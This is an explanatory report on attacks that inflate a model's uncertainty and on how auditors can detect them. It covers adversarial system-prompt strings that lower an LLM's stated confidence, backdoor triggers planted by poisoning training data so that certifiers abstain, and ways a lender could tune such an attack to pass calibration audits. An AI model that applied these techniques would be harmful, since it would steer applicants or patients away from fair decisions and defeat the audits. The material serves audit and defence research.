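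Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether changes to the prompt can lower stated confidence. Some attacks replace words with synonyms or add typing errors, starting with the words whose removal affects stated confidence most. Another appends a string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. To find an effective string, a search program starts with random strings drawn from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, keeps those that lower average confidence most, and recombines them over many rounds. The program needs access only to the model's replies. Once someone inserts the string into the system prompt, it affects every later user.

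The attacks, which required no tampering with the models, lowered average confidence by up to 30 per cent. They also often changed the answers, in some settings for every question the model had originally got right, so they disturb the model more broadly than an inflation attack should. The main tests used Llama 3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried had no effect or made matters worse. A trained trigger for stated confidence would combine the two methods, and it might keep the answers more stable, since the attacker could include them in the loss.

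### Flooding the fallback

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attack certifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no small change to an input could alter a model's answer. A system that uses a certifier issues the prediction if the proof succeeds. Otherwise, it abstains and hands the case to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

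The certifiers they study calculate a lower and an upper bound for each class's raw score over all permitted changes. The proof succeeds when the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. Suppose the predicted class is certain to score at least 1.2 and no other class can exceed 0.9. If an attack widens the bounds so that the predicted class's lower bound drops to 0.5, the proof fails, although the prediction and its confidence may be unchanged.

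The attacker plants a trigger that makes these proofs fail, either by supplying a finished model or by secretly adding records to the victim's training data. Poisoned records amounting to 1 per cent of the data lowered the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Existing backdoor defences had little or no effect.

The extra load this puts on the fallback depends on how many inputs carry the trigger. Suppose a system normally certifies 96 per cent of its inputs, but only 1 per cent of those with a trigger. If a tenth of all inputs carry one, the fallback's share of cases rises from 4 to 13.5 per cent. If all of them do, it rises to 99 per cent, and a fallback sized for occasional use has to handle almost every case. Lorenz and colleagues point out that the operator then has to accept either delays or a less reliable substitute.

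### What an auditor has to collect

A calibration check on clean reference data will pass however many cases the auditor adds, because the data contain neither the altered pixels nor the trigger. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and misleading text injected into the model's input. Low calibration error on clean inputs did not carry over to the injected ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6.90 to 52.82 per cent, and exceeded 38 per cent in six of the eight combinations. Much of that gap was overconfidence, the opposite of inflated doubt, but a test on clean inputs would have missed either.

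It is also correct to pass the model when the attacker alters inputs, because the model works as it should and the fault lies somewhere between the data source and the model. An auditor of a hospital system therefore needs both the original scans from the scanner and the versions the model received. If the model reports a confidence of 0.95 on an original and 0.60 on the version it received, something changed the scan on the way and altered the result. Ordinary compression also alters pixels, so a difference between the files alone is weak evidence of an attack.

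The auditor can also run the underconfidence attack on the reference cases to see how far uncertainty can rise. A large rise shows that the model is vulnerable, but a small one may only mean that the attack was too weak. On CIFAR-10, the model with the smallest entropy span (0.149) has a design known to hide the gradients the attack relies on, and the researchers marked its result as unreliable.

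With a trigger, the flaw is in the model itself, and an insider could use one to evade an audit. A lender could train its model to lose confidence whenever a file contains an unusual date format, then put that format into the files of applicants it wants to keep out. Reference cases from the same group would get normal confidence because they lack the format. To detect this, the auditor would have to draw cases from the lender's log of live decisions, with each file exactly as the model read it. If the lender cleaned the files before handing them over, rerunning the model on them would give a different confidence from the one in the log, for example 0.94 instead of 0.60.

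An auditor who has the model's weights may not need the log. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* claims that a trigger can be read from the weights, but its worked example is a trigger that changes answers, and one that changes only confidence might leave a different trace. For a system with a certifier, the auditor should compare the abstention rate in live use with the rate on test data, rather than measure confidence or calibration, and then look at what the extra abstentions have in common.

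## Do standard calibration checks reveal it?

Standard calibration checks can reveal Mirage, because the altered model is right far more often in the uncertainty region than its confidence implies. But the most common check, expected calibration error (ECE), averages over all cases, so a small region barely affects it. Checking each level of confidence separately works better, as long as the auditor knows how much calibration error to expect from an unaltered model.

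### From one gap to one score

An auditor runs the model on a reference set, a collection of cases with known outcomes, and sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.60 to 0.70. For each bin,

bin-wise calibration error = |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The largest of these is the maximum calibration error. ECE is their average, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

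ECE = Σ (cases in the bin / all cases) × bin-wise calibration error

Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants. It gives 900 of them a confidence of 0.95 and is correct about 95 per cent of the time. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.60. Eighty of those are hard cases, and the model is correct on 48 of them, which matches its stated confidence. The remaining 20 are the lender's targets, and the model is correct on 19 of them.

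Among the targets, accuracy exceeds confidence by 0.35. The model is correct for 67 of the 100 people in the bin, so the bin's calibration error is only 0.07. The bin holds a tenth of the applicants and the other bin has no error, so ECE is 0.007. Averaging in the hard cases reduces the gap by a factor of five, and averaging in the 900 ordinary applicants reduces it by another factor of ten.

A second model could reach the same ECE by giving all 1,000 applicants a confidence that is 0.007 too low. That would send hardly anyone to review, whereas the first model sends 20 creditworthy people there. Schneider and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever losses one assigns to mistakes, neither ECE nor maximum calibration error ranks models by how useful they are for yes-or-no decisions or for deciding when to abstain in regression. This is because changing one prediction affects these scores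 by an amount that depends on the other predictions in the bin, whereas the total loss from such decisions is the sum of the losses in each case.

ECE also leaves out the direction of the error. A model that is overconfident by 0.10 everywhere has the same score as one that is underconfident by 0.10 everywhere, although only the second could have inflated uncertainty. An auditor looking for inflation should therefore keep the sign of each bin's error.

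### What Mirage looks like in a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin of predictions. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and a point above it means underconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear anomaly in every experiment, at the confidence level that the attack targets and in the neighbouring bins.

The neighbouring bins are affected because the lowered confidences scatter around the target. With ten equal-width bins, the loan model's target of 0.60 lies on the edge between two bins, so the targeted applicants would probably fall into both. An auditor who moved the edges by 0.05 would group more of these applicants in one bin.

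The table gives the published calibration errors. The last column, calculated as the accuracy in the region minus the target confidence, estimates the error an auditor would find by testing only the targeted cases.

| Dataset | ECE before Mirage | ECE after Mirage | Error in the targeted bin | Estimated gap in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | 0.3721 | 0.57 |
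| CIFAR-100 | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 | 0.73 |
| UTKFace | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 | 0.40 |
| Credit | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 | 0.34 |
| Adult | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 | 0.21 |

On Credit, the bin-wise error is only about a third of the gap in the region. If the predictions for applicants outside the region are calibrated, about two-thirds of the applicants in the bin are ordinary hard cases. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation suggests that four in five images in the targeted bin are willows.

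The number of classes probably explains much of this difference. With 20 classes, confidence can fall to 0.05, and few ordinary photographs fall near the target of 0.19. With a yes-or-no answer, confidence can't fall below 0.50, so every hard case falls in the same narrow range that the attacker has to use. This makes the attack harder to detect in decisions about loans or benefits, where a yes-or-no model is a natural choice.

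A reliability diagram usually doesn't show how many cases each point represents. Chance can move a point based on five predictions as far from the diagonal as deliberate targeting moves a point based on 500 applicants, so the auditor also needs the counts.

### A tolerance of 0.01 to 0.03

No model is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor has to tolerate some error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an expected calibration error of, for instance, 0.01 to 0.03, but their results show that a fixed tolerance works poorly.

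At a tolerance of 0.03, the attacked Credit and Adult models pass, while the honest Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models fail. At 0.01, all five attacked models fail, but so do all the honest ones except Credit. At 0.02, the honest Credit and Adult models pass and the attacked ones fail, but the models for the other three datasets fail with or without the attack.

No other value would work for all five. The honest UTKFace model has an ECE of 0.0671, nearly three times that of the attacked Adult model. The UTKFace task is to guess people's ages from photographs, which is harder than the Adult task of predicting whether they earn more than $50,000.

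The researchers advise auditors to loosen the tolerance for images and other complex data, and to tighten it where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. A tolerance of 0.07 would separate the honest and attacked models on both image datasets, but an auditor would choose that value only after learning that the honest models score almost 0.07.

They also say that a looser tolerance may be justified when some classes are rare, since calibration errors tend to be larger for those classes. This is statistically reasonable, but it gives the most room to an attacker who targets a small minority.

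Comparing each model with a version whose uncertainty has not been inflated works much better. Mirage multiplied ECE by 2.1 to 3.1 on every dataset, so a rule that failed any model whose ECE had at least doubled would have caught all five attacks. In a real audit, however, the lender has no reason to hand over the uninflated version.

### Testing each bin

The audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose uses a stricter test than ECE, although they describe its tolerance α as a limit on ECE. For each bin, it checks whether

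α × number of cases ≥ |number of correct answers − sum of the confidences|

The model passes only if every bin does. Dividing both sides by the number of cases in the bin shows that the test limits each bin's error to α. A model that passes must also have an ECE of at most α, because ECE is a weighted average of the bin errors. But a model can have an ECE below α and still fail the bin-wise test. In the example with 1,000 applicants, ECE is 0.007, well below α = 0.03. The bin-wise test allows the lower bin a difference of 3, but the difference is |67 − 60| = 7, so the model fails.

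A comment beside the test in the published algorithm gives a different formula, which sums the absolute differences for individual cases. Anyone who implemented that formula instead of the test would fail honest models. In a perfectly calibrated bin with a confidence of 0.60, correct answers differ from the confidence by 0.40 and wrong ones by 0.60, so the average difference is 0.48.

With the correct formula, all five attacked models fail at 0.03, since the smallest error in a targeted bin is 0.0916. Some honest models also fail. The researchers don't give bin-wise errors for the honest models, but a model's largest bin error must be at least as large as its ECE. The honest Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models have ECEs above 0.03, so they fail the bin-wise test too. The honest Credit and Adult models might pass or fail.

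A tolerance of 0.09 would still catch all five attacks. It is unknown whether any honest model would pass it, because a model with a low ECE can have one badly miscalibrated bin if that bin contains few cases.

Small calibration errors are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated bin has a confidence of 0.60 and contains 200 cases. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 0.035, so the measured error will exceed 0.03 nearly four times in ten. The auditor would need about 1,070 cases in the bin for a difference of 0.03 to equal two standard errors. A gap as large as the 0.34 among the targeted loan applicants is much easier to detect, because it is nearly ten standard errors even with 200 cases.

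The tolerance therefore has to depend on the number of cases in the bin and on how miscalibrated a model without deliberately inflated uncertainty would be there. Rabanser and colleagues recommend using confidence intervals to account for the number of cases, and a baseline study to measure typical calibration error on representative data after temperature scaling. They also suggest testing on data from different periods and groups, because a tolerance based on one dataset may not suit another.

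The baseline has to come from a similar model as well as similar data. One of the adversarially trained image classifiers described earlier was underconfident by 0.39 before any attack, a larger error than Mirage caused in the targeted bin on four of the five datasets. If a hospital used such a classifier and the auditor's baseline came from ordinary ones, the hospital would appear to have deliberately inflated the model's uncertainty. An auditor with access to the training data could train an ordinary model of the same design and compare the two bin by bin. Without that data, the auditor must rely on similar models from other institutions or an older one from the same institution, which may itself contain inflated uncertainty.

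Recalibrating the lender's model would not undo the attack. Temperature scaling changes every confidence by the same rule, and in a yes-or-no problem it does not change the applicants' order from most to least confident. The targeted people would still be near the bottom, so a lender that referred the least certain tenth of its applicants would refer the same people. In his thesis, Rabanser explains that calibration alone cannot correct errors in how a model ranks its cases.

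### An increase too large for the region

On CIFAR-100, ECE rose by 0.1159, from 0.0662 to 0.1821, although only 1 per cent of the images are willows. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that changes to the willows cannot account for this rise.

Give each case a value d, equal to 1 minus the confidence if the answer is right and to minus the confidence if it is wrong. With N cases in total,

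ECE = (1/N) × Σ over bins |sum of d in the bin|

Every d lies between −1 and 1. If an attacker changes one case, removing it from its old bin and adding it to its new one each change a bin's sum by at most 1, so ECE moves by at most 2/N. Changing a share s of the cases therefore moves ECE by at most 2s.

For the willows, s is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, less than a fifth of the reported rise. For a rise that large, the model's confidence or answer must have changed on at least 5.8 per cent of all the images.

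The neural network's predictions must have changed on some images without trees. A network that loses confidence in willows may also lose some in similar images, such as oaks and maples. But the five kinds of tree together make up only 5 per cent of the images, so changed predictions on all of them could raise ECE by no more than 0.10.

The extra round of training may also have disturbed the model's calibration in general. The researchers applied temperature scaling before this training, and further training with cross-entropy can make a network overconfident again. But this probably doesn't explain the whole rise in ECE, because a similar rise should then appear at other values of ε. At ε = 0.50, ECE was 0.1283, a rise only about half as large. At ε = 0 and ε = 0.80, it was 0.0702 and 0.0684, hardly different from the honest model's.

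An error in the calculation or the table would also explain the figure. The code that Rabanser and colleagues released includes a file for computing calibration metrics and a notebook for the image experiments, so someone could rerun the experiment and split the calibration error among willows, other trees and all other classes. Until then, the cause is unknown, and the high ECE on CIFAR-100 is not good evidence that ECE can detect an attack on 1 per cent of cases.

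None of the other datasets exceeds the 2s limit, but the limit is loose because it assumes the worst for every case. If the honest model was well calibrated for the targets and the attack changed nothing else, ECE should rise by at most about s times the gap in the region.

| Dataset | Share of cases in the region | Rise expected from the region | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 5.31% | 0.030 | 0.058 |
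| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Adult | 8.39% | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The region accounts for roughly all of the rise on UTKFace and more than all of it on Adult, but little more than a third of it on Credit. The loss of confidence that the researchers observed just outside the region may explain some of the rest.

The Credit result matters because it is the closest to the lender's situation. An attack on the same applicants with no side effects on others would have raised ECE from 0.0094 to at most about 0.017, which would pass at the 0.02 tolerance that seemed to work for the loan data. Small attacks can probably be made harder to detect than the published ECE figures suggest.

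### Can the attacker choose ε to pass?

A higher ε narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack at two higher values:

| Dataset | ECE at ε = 0.50 | ECE at ε = 0.80 | Bin error at ε = 0.50 | Bin error at ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.0589 | 0.0418 | 0.2238 | 0.1073 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1283 | 0.0684 | 0.1572 | 0.1219 |
| UTKFace | 0.1102 | 0.0829 | 0.2151 | 0.0912 |
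| Credit | 0.0201 | 0.0153 | 0.0728 | 0.0419 |
| Adult | 0.0198 | 0.0161 | 0.0627 | 0.0491 |

Both errors fall as ε rises. At ε = 0.80, the CIFAR-100 model's ECE is only 3 per cent above the honest model's, and the attacked Credit and Adult models would pass an ECE tolerance of 0.02. The bin-wise errors remain above 0.03 throughout, which is another reason to prefer the bin-wise test.

The researchers argue that evasion defeats the attacker's purpose, because a higher ε also mixes the targets with everyone else. How much this protects applicants depends on the abstention threshold. If the model abstains at an uncertainty of 0.30, the attacker must lower confidence to 0.70. For applicants the model gets right 94 per cent of the time, that leaves a gap of at least 0.24 between confidence and accuracy. If the lender refers anyone with an uncertainty of 0.10 or more, a confidence of 0.90 is enough,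 and the gap shrinks to 0.04. Ordinary cases in the same bin would reduce the gap further, and the auditor could hardly tell it from chance.

An institution that demands very high confidence therefore needs to understate the model's confidence only slightly to turn somebody away. The policy would also refer many people whom the lender wants to serve for review, because a calibrated model that is right about 92 per cent of the time must give many ordinary applicants a confidence below 0.90. A lender could accept this if it was willing to review a large share of its applicants, or if it reviewed the favoured ones quickly.

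### Why accuracy needs checking too

A model can also pass a calibration check if its accuracy is as low as its confidence. This happened when Rabanser and colleagues set ε to zero, which removes the extra probability given to the true class.

| Dataset | Accuracy in the region at ε = 0 | Random guessing | Overall accuracy, before → after | ECE at ε = 0 | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
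| Gaussian mixture | 33.79% | 33.3% | 97.62% → 94.17% | 0.0399 | 0.0335 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.11% | 5.0% | 83.98% → 82.43% | 0.0702 | 0.0691 |
| UTKFace | 9.14% | 8.3% | 56.91% → 42.28% | 0.0813 | 0.0667 |
| Credit | 51.34% | 50.0% | 91.71% → 90.96% | 0.0138 | 0.0254 |
| Adult | 50.84% | 50.0% | 85.02% → 78.13% | 0.0155 | 0.0242 |

Accuracy and confidence in the region both fell to about the level of random guessing, so they agree. A yes-or-no model that guesses at random and reports a confidence of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated. On Credit and Adult, the model would pass an ECE tolerance of 0.02, and its targeted bin would pass the bin-wise test at 0.03, even though the attack has left the model unable to assess the targeted people.

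An accuracy check easily detects this version on UTKFace, where overall accuracy falls by almost 15 percentage points, but the drop on Credit is easy to miss. On Adult, overall accuracy falls by nearly 7 points. Lost accuracy in the targeted region explains only about 2 of those points, so the training must also have damaged predictions for people the attack did not target.

For the targeted group, the two checks are connected by simple arithmetic:

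(accuracy now − confidence) + (honest accuracy − accuracy now) = honest accuracy − confidence

The first term is the calibration gap and the second is the loss of accuracy. For the loan applicants, the total is 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34. Mirage puts all of it into the first term. With ε = 0, confidence would fall further and nearly all of the total would move to the second term. An attacker could also split the total evenly, with a calibration gap and an accuracy loss of 0.17 each. On the loan data, that would reduce overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

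An auditor who tests both calibration and accuracy has an advantage. Once the attacker has chosen a confidence low enough to trigger abstention, the calibration error and the loss of accuracy add up to a fixed total, so reducing one increases the other. To use this, the auditor needs to know how accurate an honest model would be for the same people, so the accuracy check needs a baseline too.

The cruder attack may also harm the lender less than it seems to, because the lender could keep the original, accurate model for its own decisions and deploy the damaged one only to justify the referrals. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that a company will keep its deployed model accurate out of self-interest.

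### Checking a model that predicts quantities

For a regression model, the auditor can check interval coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the intervals the model reports. For a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval is the predicted mean plus or minus 1.96 reported standard deviations, and the 50 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus 0.67 standard deviations. If the model is calibrated, these intervals contain 95 and 50 per cent of the outcomes. If the reported variance is too high, they contain more.

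The auditor can also divide each error by the spread that the model reported for that case:

standardized residual = (outcome − predicted mean) / reported standard deviation

For a calibrated model, the average squared ratio of prediction error to reported standard deviation is 1. If the predicted mean is accurate but the reported standard deviation is k times too large, the average is 1/k².

In the synthetic regression attack by Rabanser and colleagues, the target standard deviation at x = −2.5 is 2, about eight times the true noise. The paper gives no coverage rates or residuals for the attacked model, but the target is enough to calculate how many cases a test would need to detect the inflation. The calculation assumes an accurate mean, bell-shaped noise and a test at the 5 per cent level, so an honest model would fail at most one time in 20.

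| Check | Expected from an honest model | Expected from the attacked model | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 5% of outcomes outside | Almost none outside | 59 without a miss |
| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | 4.55% outside | Almost none outside | 65 without a miss |
| 50% interval | 50% outside | Almost none outside | 5 without a miss |
| Average squared standardized residual | 1 | 1/64 | 2 or 3 |

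The first three numbers come from calculating how many outcomes in a row an interval must contain before chance becomes a poor explanation. A calibrated 95 per cent interval has a 4.8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of containing 59 in a row, and a calibrated 50 per cent interval has a 3.1 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of containing five. The attacked model's 50 per cent interval extends more than five true standard deviations either side of the mean, so outcomes would almost never fall outside it.

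Auditors tend to report 95 per cent intervals, but these are poor at revealing inflated uncertainty because they already contain nearly all outcomes, which leaves little room for coverage to rise. Detecting the inflation with a narrower interval takes about a twelfth as many cases here.

A test on the squared residuals needs even fewer cases because it uses the size of each error. It would catch the attack about 96 per cent of the time with two cases and almost always with three. This small sample size depends heavily on the noise being bell-shaped. If most errors are tiny and a few are huge, a model whose uncertainty has not been inflated could easily produce two or three very small residuals in a row. An auditor would want more cases than the minimum for any of these tests.

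These numbers apply to cases inside the region. If the region holds 2 per cent of the reference set and the auditor tests the whole set together, coverage of the 50 per cent interval rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. Detecting that rise at two standard errors takes about 10,000 cases. For the 95 per cent interval, coverage rises from 95 to 95.1 per cent, and detecting it would take about 190,000 cases.

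Sorting the cases by reported variance and testing each level separately avoids much of this dilution, just as bins do for a classifier. This would work especially well in the synthetic experiment, where the attacker's target variance of 4 is four times the highest true noise variance, so few other cases would fall in the same level as the targeted ones. A more careful attacker would choose a variance of 1, the true value at the noisiest point. The targeted cases would then share a level with cases that really are noisy, and the coverage measured for that level would be closer to normal.

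The test must also detect coverage that is too high. Many checks are designed to catch overconfidence, so they fail a model only when too many outcomes lie outside its intervals. Inflating the variance makes such misses rarer, so a one-sided check would give the attacked model a better result than the unaltered one.

Accuracy also matters, because the penalty as printed doesn't keep the predicted mean correct. A small error makes little difference to the test. If the mean at x = −2.5 were off by one and a half times the true noise, the outcomes would still fall well inside the inflated 50 per cent interval. But if the mean drifted until typical errors reached 2, the reported standard deviation, the average squared standardized residual would be close to 1 and the high variance would look justified. An auditor can catch this by comparing the mean squared error in the region, which would be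 about 4, with an honest model's, which would be about 0.06.

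## Which blind spots remain, and which finer audits close them?

A calibration check measures errors only for the people in the reference set, and it averages them over the bins or groups the auditor chose. Even a bin-by-bin check can therefore pass an inflated model if the targeted people are missing from the data, or if other people's errors offset theirs. It can also pass a model whose low confidence for one group matches its real error rate because the lender made its predictions for that group worse.

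### When the targeted people are missing

Rabanser and colleagues tested how much coverage matters by deleting a growing share of the uncertainty region's cases, and no others, from the reference set. On every dataset, the attack became harder to detect as they deleted more cases.

A rough calculation for the loan data shows how quickly the evidence weakens. It uses the earlier estimates for the targeted bin, where a third of the cases are targets with a gap of 0.34 and the rest are calibrated.

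| Share of targets deleted | Targets left | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 194 | 0.114 |
| 50% | 97 | 0.068 |
| 80% | 39 | 0.031 |
| 90% | 19 | 0.016 |

At a tolerance of 0.03, the model passes the audit once about four-fifths of the targets are missing. The remaining 37 or so would expose the attack if the auditor tested them separately, but they share a bin with ten times as many ordinary cases.

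Ordinary record-keeping can cause this gap. Applicants who give up during a review never receive a loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid. A reference set built from the lender's past loans will therefore contain few targets, even if the lender hides nothing. The auditor needs outcomes from before the model came into use, or from other lenders that accepted similar people.

A lender could also leave the targets out of the audit data on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues' audit can run on a hidden reference set that the company supplies, which costs less than collecting new cases. But the auditor must then trust the company to supply representative data, so the researchers suggest this option for less adversarial settings, such as quality checks.

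Some test sets contain no cases from a group that an audit needs to check. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that detect melanoma, partly on 603 images of skin lesions from a New York hospital. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types, from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI). The dataset has 46 images of type I, 333 of type II, 202 of type III, 22 of type IV and none of types V and VI. No audit on these images could reveal inflated uncertainty about patients with the darkest skin.

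The remedy is to set a minimum number of cases for each group instead of drawing the reference set at random. For a group that the auditor already suspects, that minimum is small. If the model is calibrated for n people who all have confidence c, the standard error of its accuracy is √(c(1 − c)/n). For a gap to equal three standard errors, the auditor needs

n = 9 × c(1 − c) / gap²

This gives a sample of about 20 targeted applicants on the loan data, where accuracy in the region is about 0.94 and confidence 0.60, and about 50 targeted people on Adult, where the figures are 0.76 and 0.55. An auditor who raises the alarm at two standard errors would then catch the loan attack about 97 per cent of the time and the Adult attack almost 90 per cent. A random sample would need about 900 people on the loan data, or about 600 on Adult, to include that many targets.

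### When errors cancel

Suppose a lender's model gives 220 applicants a confidence of 0.60:

| Group | Applicants | Correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 50 | 47 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
| Hard cases | 170 | 85 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Everyone | 220 | 132 | 0.60 | 0 |

The bin has no calibration error, although the model is wrong about its own reliability for everyone in it.

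A lender could arrange this deliberately. A calibrated model would give the hard cases a confidence of 0.50, because it gets only about half of them right. Raising that to 0.60 doesn't change the model's answers, and with an abstention threshold of 0.30 these cases all go to review anyway, so the lender loses nothing. But hiding each target takes 3.4 hard cases. To hide all 194 targets in the loan data's reference set, the lender would need about 660 hard cases, which would have to account for nearly half of the model's errors. Partial cancellation requires fewer and may be enough to bring a bin under the tolerance.

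The remedy is subgroup calibration, which measures the gap separately in each group. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a version called multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups. According to Dominique and colleagues, the method checks only groups specified in advance and needs very many cases to give any statistical guarantee.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated cancellation in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* to find out which tests detect it. Each simulated case had a true success rate near 0.35 or 0.65 and belonged to one of two groups of equal size. In most of the simulations with an error, the stated confidence was too low for one group and too high for the other by the same amount, so it was right on average. In others, the model reported about 0.29 instead of 0.35 and 0.71 instead of 0.65 for both groups.

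The researchers compared four tests, all of which use the difference between the outcome and the stated confidence:

- The confidence-only test averages this difference at each confidence level.
- The group-only test compares the two groups and ignores the confidence level.
- The combined test averages the difference for each combination of group and confidence level.
- The learned test uses 500 extra labelled cases to predict the errors, then checks whether new errors follow the prediction.

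The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 2,000 repetitions. When there is nothing to detect, each test should raise an alarm about 5 per cent of the time.

| Error in the stated confidence | Cases | Confidence only | Group only | Combined | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors of 0.05 in the two groups | 100 | 5% | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Same | 500 | 5% | 65% | 44% | 47% |
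| Same | 2,000 | 6% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Opposite errors of 0.35 in the two groups | 100 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distorted equally for both groups | 500 | 68% | 5% | 56% | 61% |

An error of 0.35 is about the size of the gap that Mirage left on the loan data. With 100 cases, the other three tests detected the error every time, while the confidence-only test did no better than chance. More data would not help the confidence-only test, because the errors at each confidence level average exactly zero.

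The last row shows that testing by group alone isn't enough either. A lender could lower the model's confidence for some members of a group and raise it for others, so that the group's average error is zero. The combined test detects both patterns. It needs somewhat more data than a narrower test that matches the error, but an auditor seldom knows in advance which narrower test to use.

These simulations are simpler than a real audit because the tests were given each case's exact group. Dey and colleagues also audited real confidence scores from language models after recalibrating them. Across 30 experimental settings, a test that used only the score found errors in 7, while one that used more features found errors in all 30. Those tests are approximate, though, and a more conservative version found no errors in any setting.

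### When nobody knows which group to test

An auditor who doesn't know the uncertainty region has to search for it, and a wide search produces false alarms. A calibrated group's measured calibration error exceeds two standard errors in the suspicious direction about 2.3 per cent of the time. If the auditor tests 100 unrelated calibrated groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90 per cent.

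To keep that chance at 2.3 per cent for the whole search, the auditor can divide that figure by the number of groups and raise the alarm level to match. The table shows how many cases from the region the auditor then needs for the expected gap to exceed the alarm level by one standard error, as in the calculation for a known group.

| Groups searched | Alarm level, in standard errors | Loan applicants needed | People needed on Adult |
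|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 19 | 51 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 42 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 65 | 175 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 87 | 235 |

The number of targets an audit needs rises slowly as it searches more groups. If ten features are each cut into five ranges, the combinations of three features give 15,000 groups in total, and the 194 targets in the loan data would be more than enough to search them all.

Listing a group that resembles the region is harder. Suppose only a quarter of the people in the auditor's closest group at the targeted confidence level are targets, and the model is calibrated for the rest. The group's gap is then a quarter of the region's, so a search of 10,000 groups would need about 1,040 people from that group, but the reference set would contain only about 780. The lender picked its targets by combining age, credit score and loan purpose, so an auditor who checked these one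 at a time could easily miss the group.

Feng and colleagues' test, which they describe in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023), learns where to look instead of working through a list. It adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which statisticians use to detect the point at which a series of measurements changes. As Dominique and colleagues explain it, the basic version works like this:

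1. The auditor splits the reference set in two.
2. On one part, the auditor trains several models to predict where the audited model will be wrong, and in which direction.
3. The auditor applies these models to the other part and ranks its cases from the largest predicted error to the smallest.
4. Going down the ranking, the auditor adds up the actual errors, giving more weight to cases with a larger predicted error. If the predictions are good, the total climbs and then levels off.
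5. The auditor compares the highest total with those from simulations of a perfectly calibrated model.

The ranking makes a large difference. Half of the loan data's reference set would contain about 4,500 applicants, 97 of them targets. The model would be right about 33 more of those targets than its confidence implies. If the ranking put all the targets first, that surplus would be almost seven standard errors. Without a ranking, the random errors of the other 4,400 applicants would hide it. If their confidence averaged 0.92, the same surplus would be less than two standard errors. (This calculation leaves out the weights, and a real ranking would be less than perfect.)

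To find out who is affected, the auditor shuffles one feature at a time among the cases and recalculates the test result. If shuffling age greatly lowers the result, age helps to define the affected group. The auditor should test the model's confidence in its answer against whether that answer was right. Testing the predicted probability of repayment instead would split the evidence between errors in opposite directions, because inflation makes that probability too low for people who will probably repay and too high for people who probably won't.

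Dominique and colleagues ran the test on the winner of a 2020 melanoma-detection competition, which combines 18 types of image network, and on two of its component networks. The test showed that all three overestimated the risk for some patients and underestimated it for others. Age was the most important patient characteristic for the full system, and the hospital that took the image also mattered for the component networks.

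Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with enough data the test would reject any model with a real error, however small. An auditor looking for inflation might set it at 0.10, well below the gap of 0.34 on the loan data but above many ordinary errors. They did not test a deliberately altered model, so how well this would work against Mirage is unknown.

The search also depends on the features it uses, and the willow photographs have no form fields such as age or credit score. Dominique and colleagues gave their error-predicting models some of the audited network's internal signals as well as the patients' details. An auditor without access to those signals could extract features with a separate image network, but those features might describe the region less well.

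A search can find groups that nobody expected. Dey and colleagues used decision trees, which split cases by simple rules, to look for errors in language models' confidence. In one group of 510 answers, the average confidence was 0.92, but only about 1 per cent were correct. Nearly all of these answers had been cut off by a length limit. This was overconfidence rather than inflated uncertainty, but an auditor can use the same search to look for underconfidence.

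No search can guarantee success, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can build a model with hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

### When the group is small

Splitting the reference set into many groups leaves few cases in each, which can make a calibrated model look unfair. ECE uses absolute values, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a yes-or-no model is perfectly calibrated for two groups, and its confidences are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1. With ten bins, a group of 100 people would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, and a group of 10,000 about 0.01. An auditor who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the model was worse calibrated for the smaller group. Subtracting average confidence from average accuracy in each group, and keeping the sign, avoids this bias.

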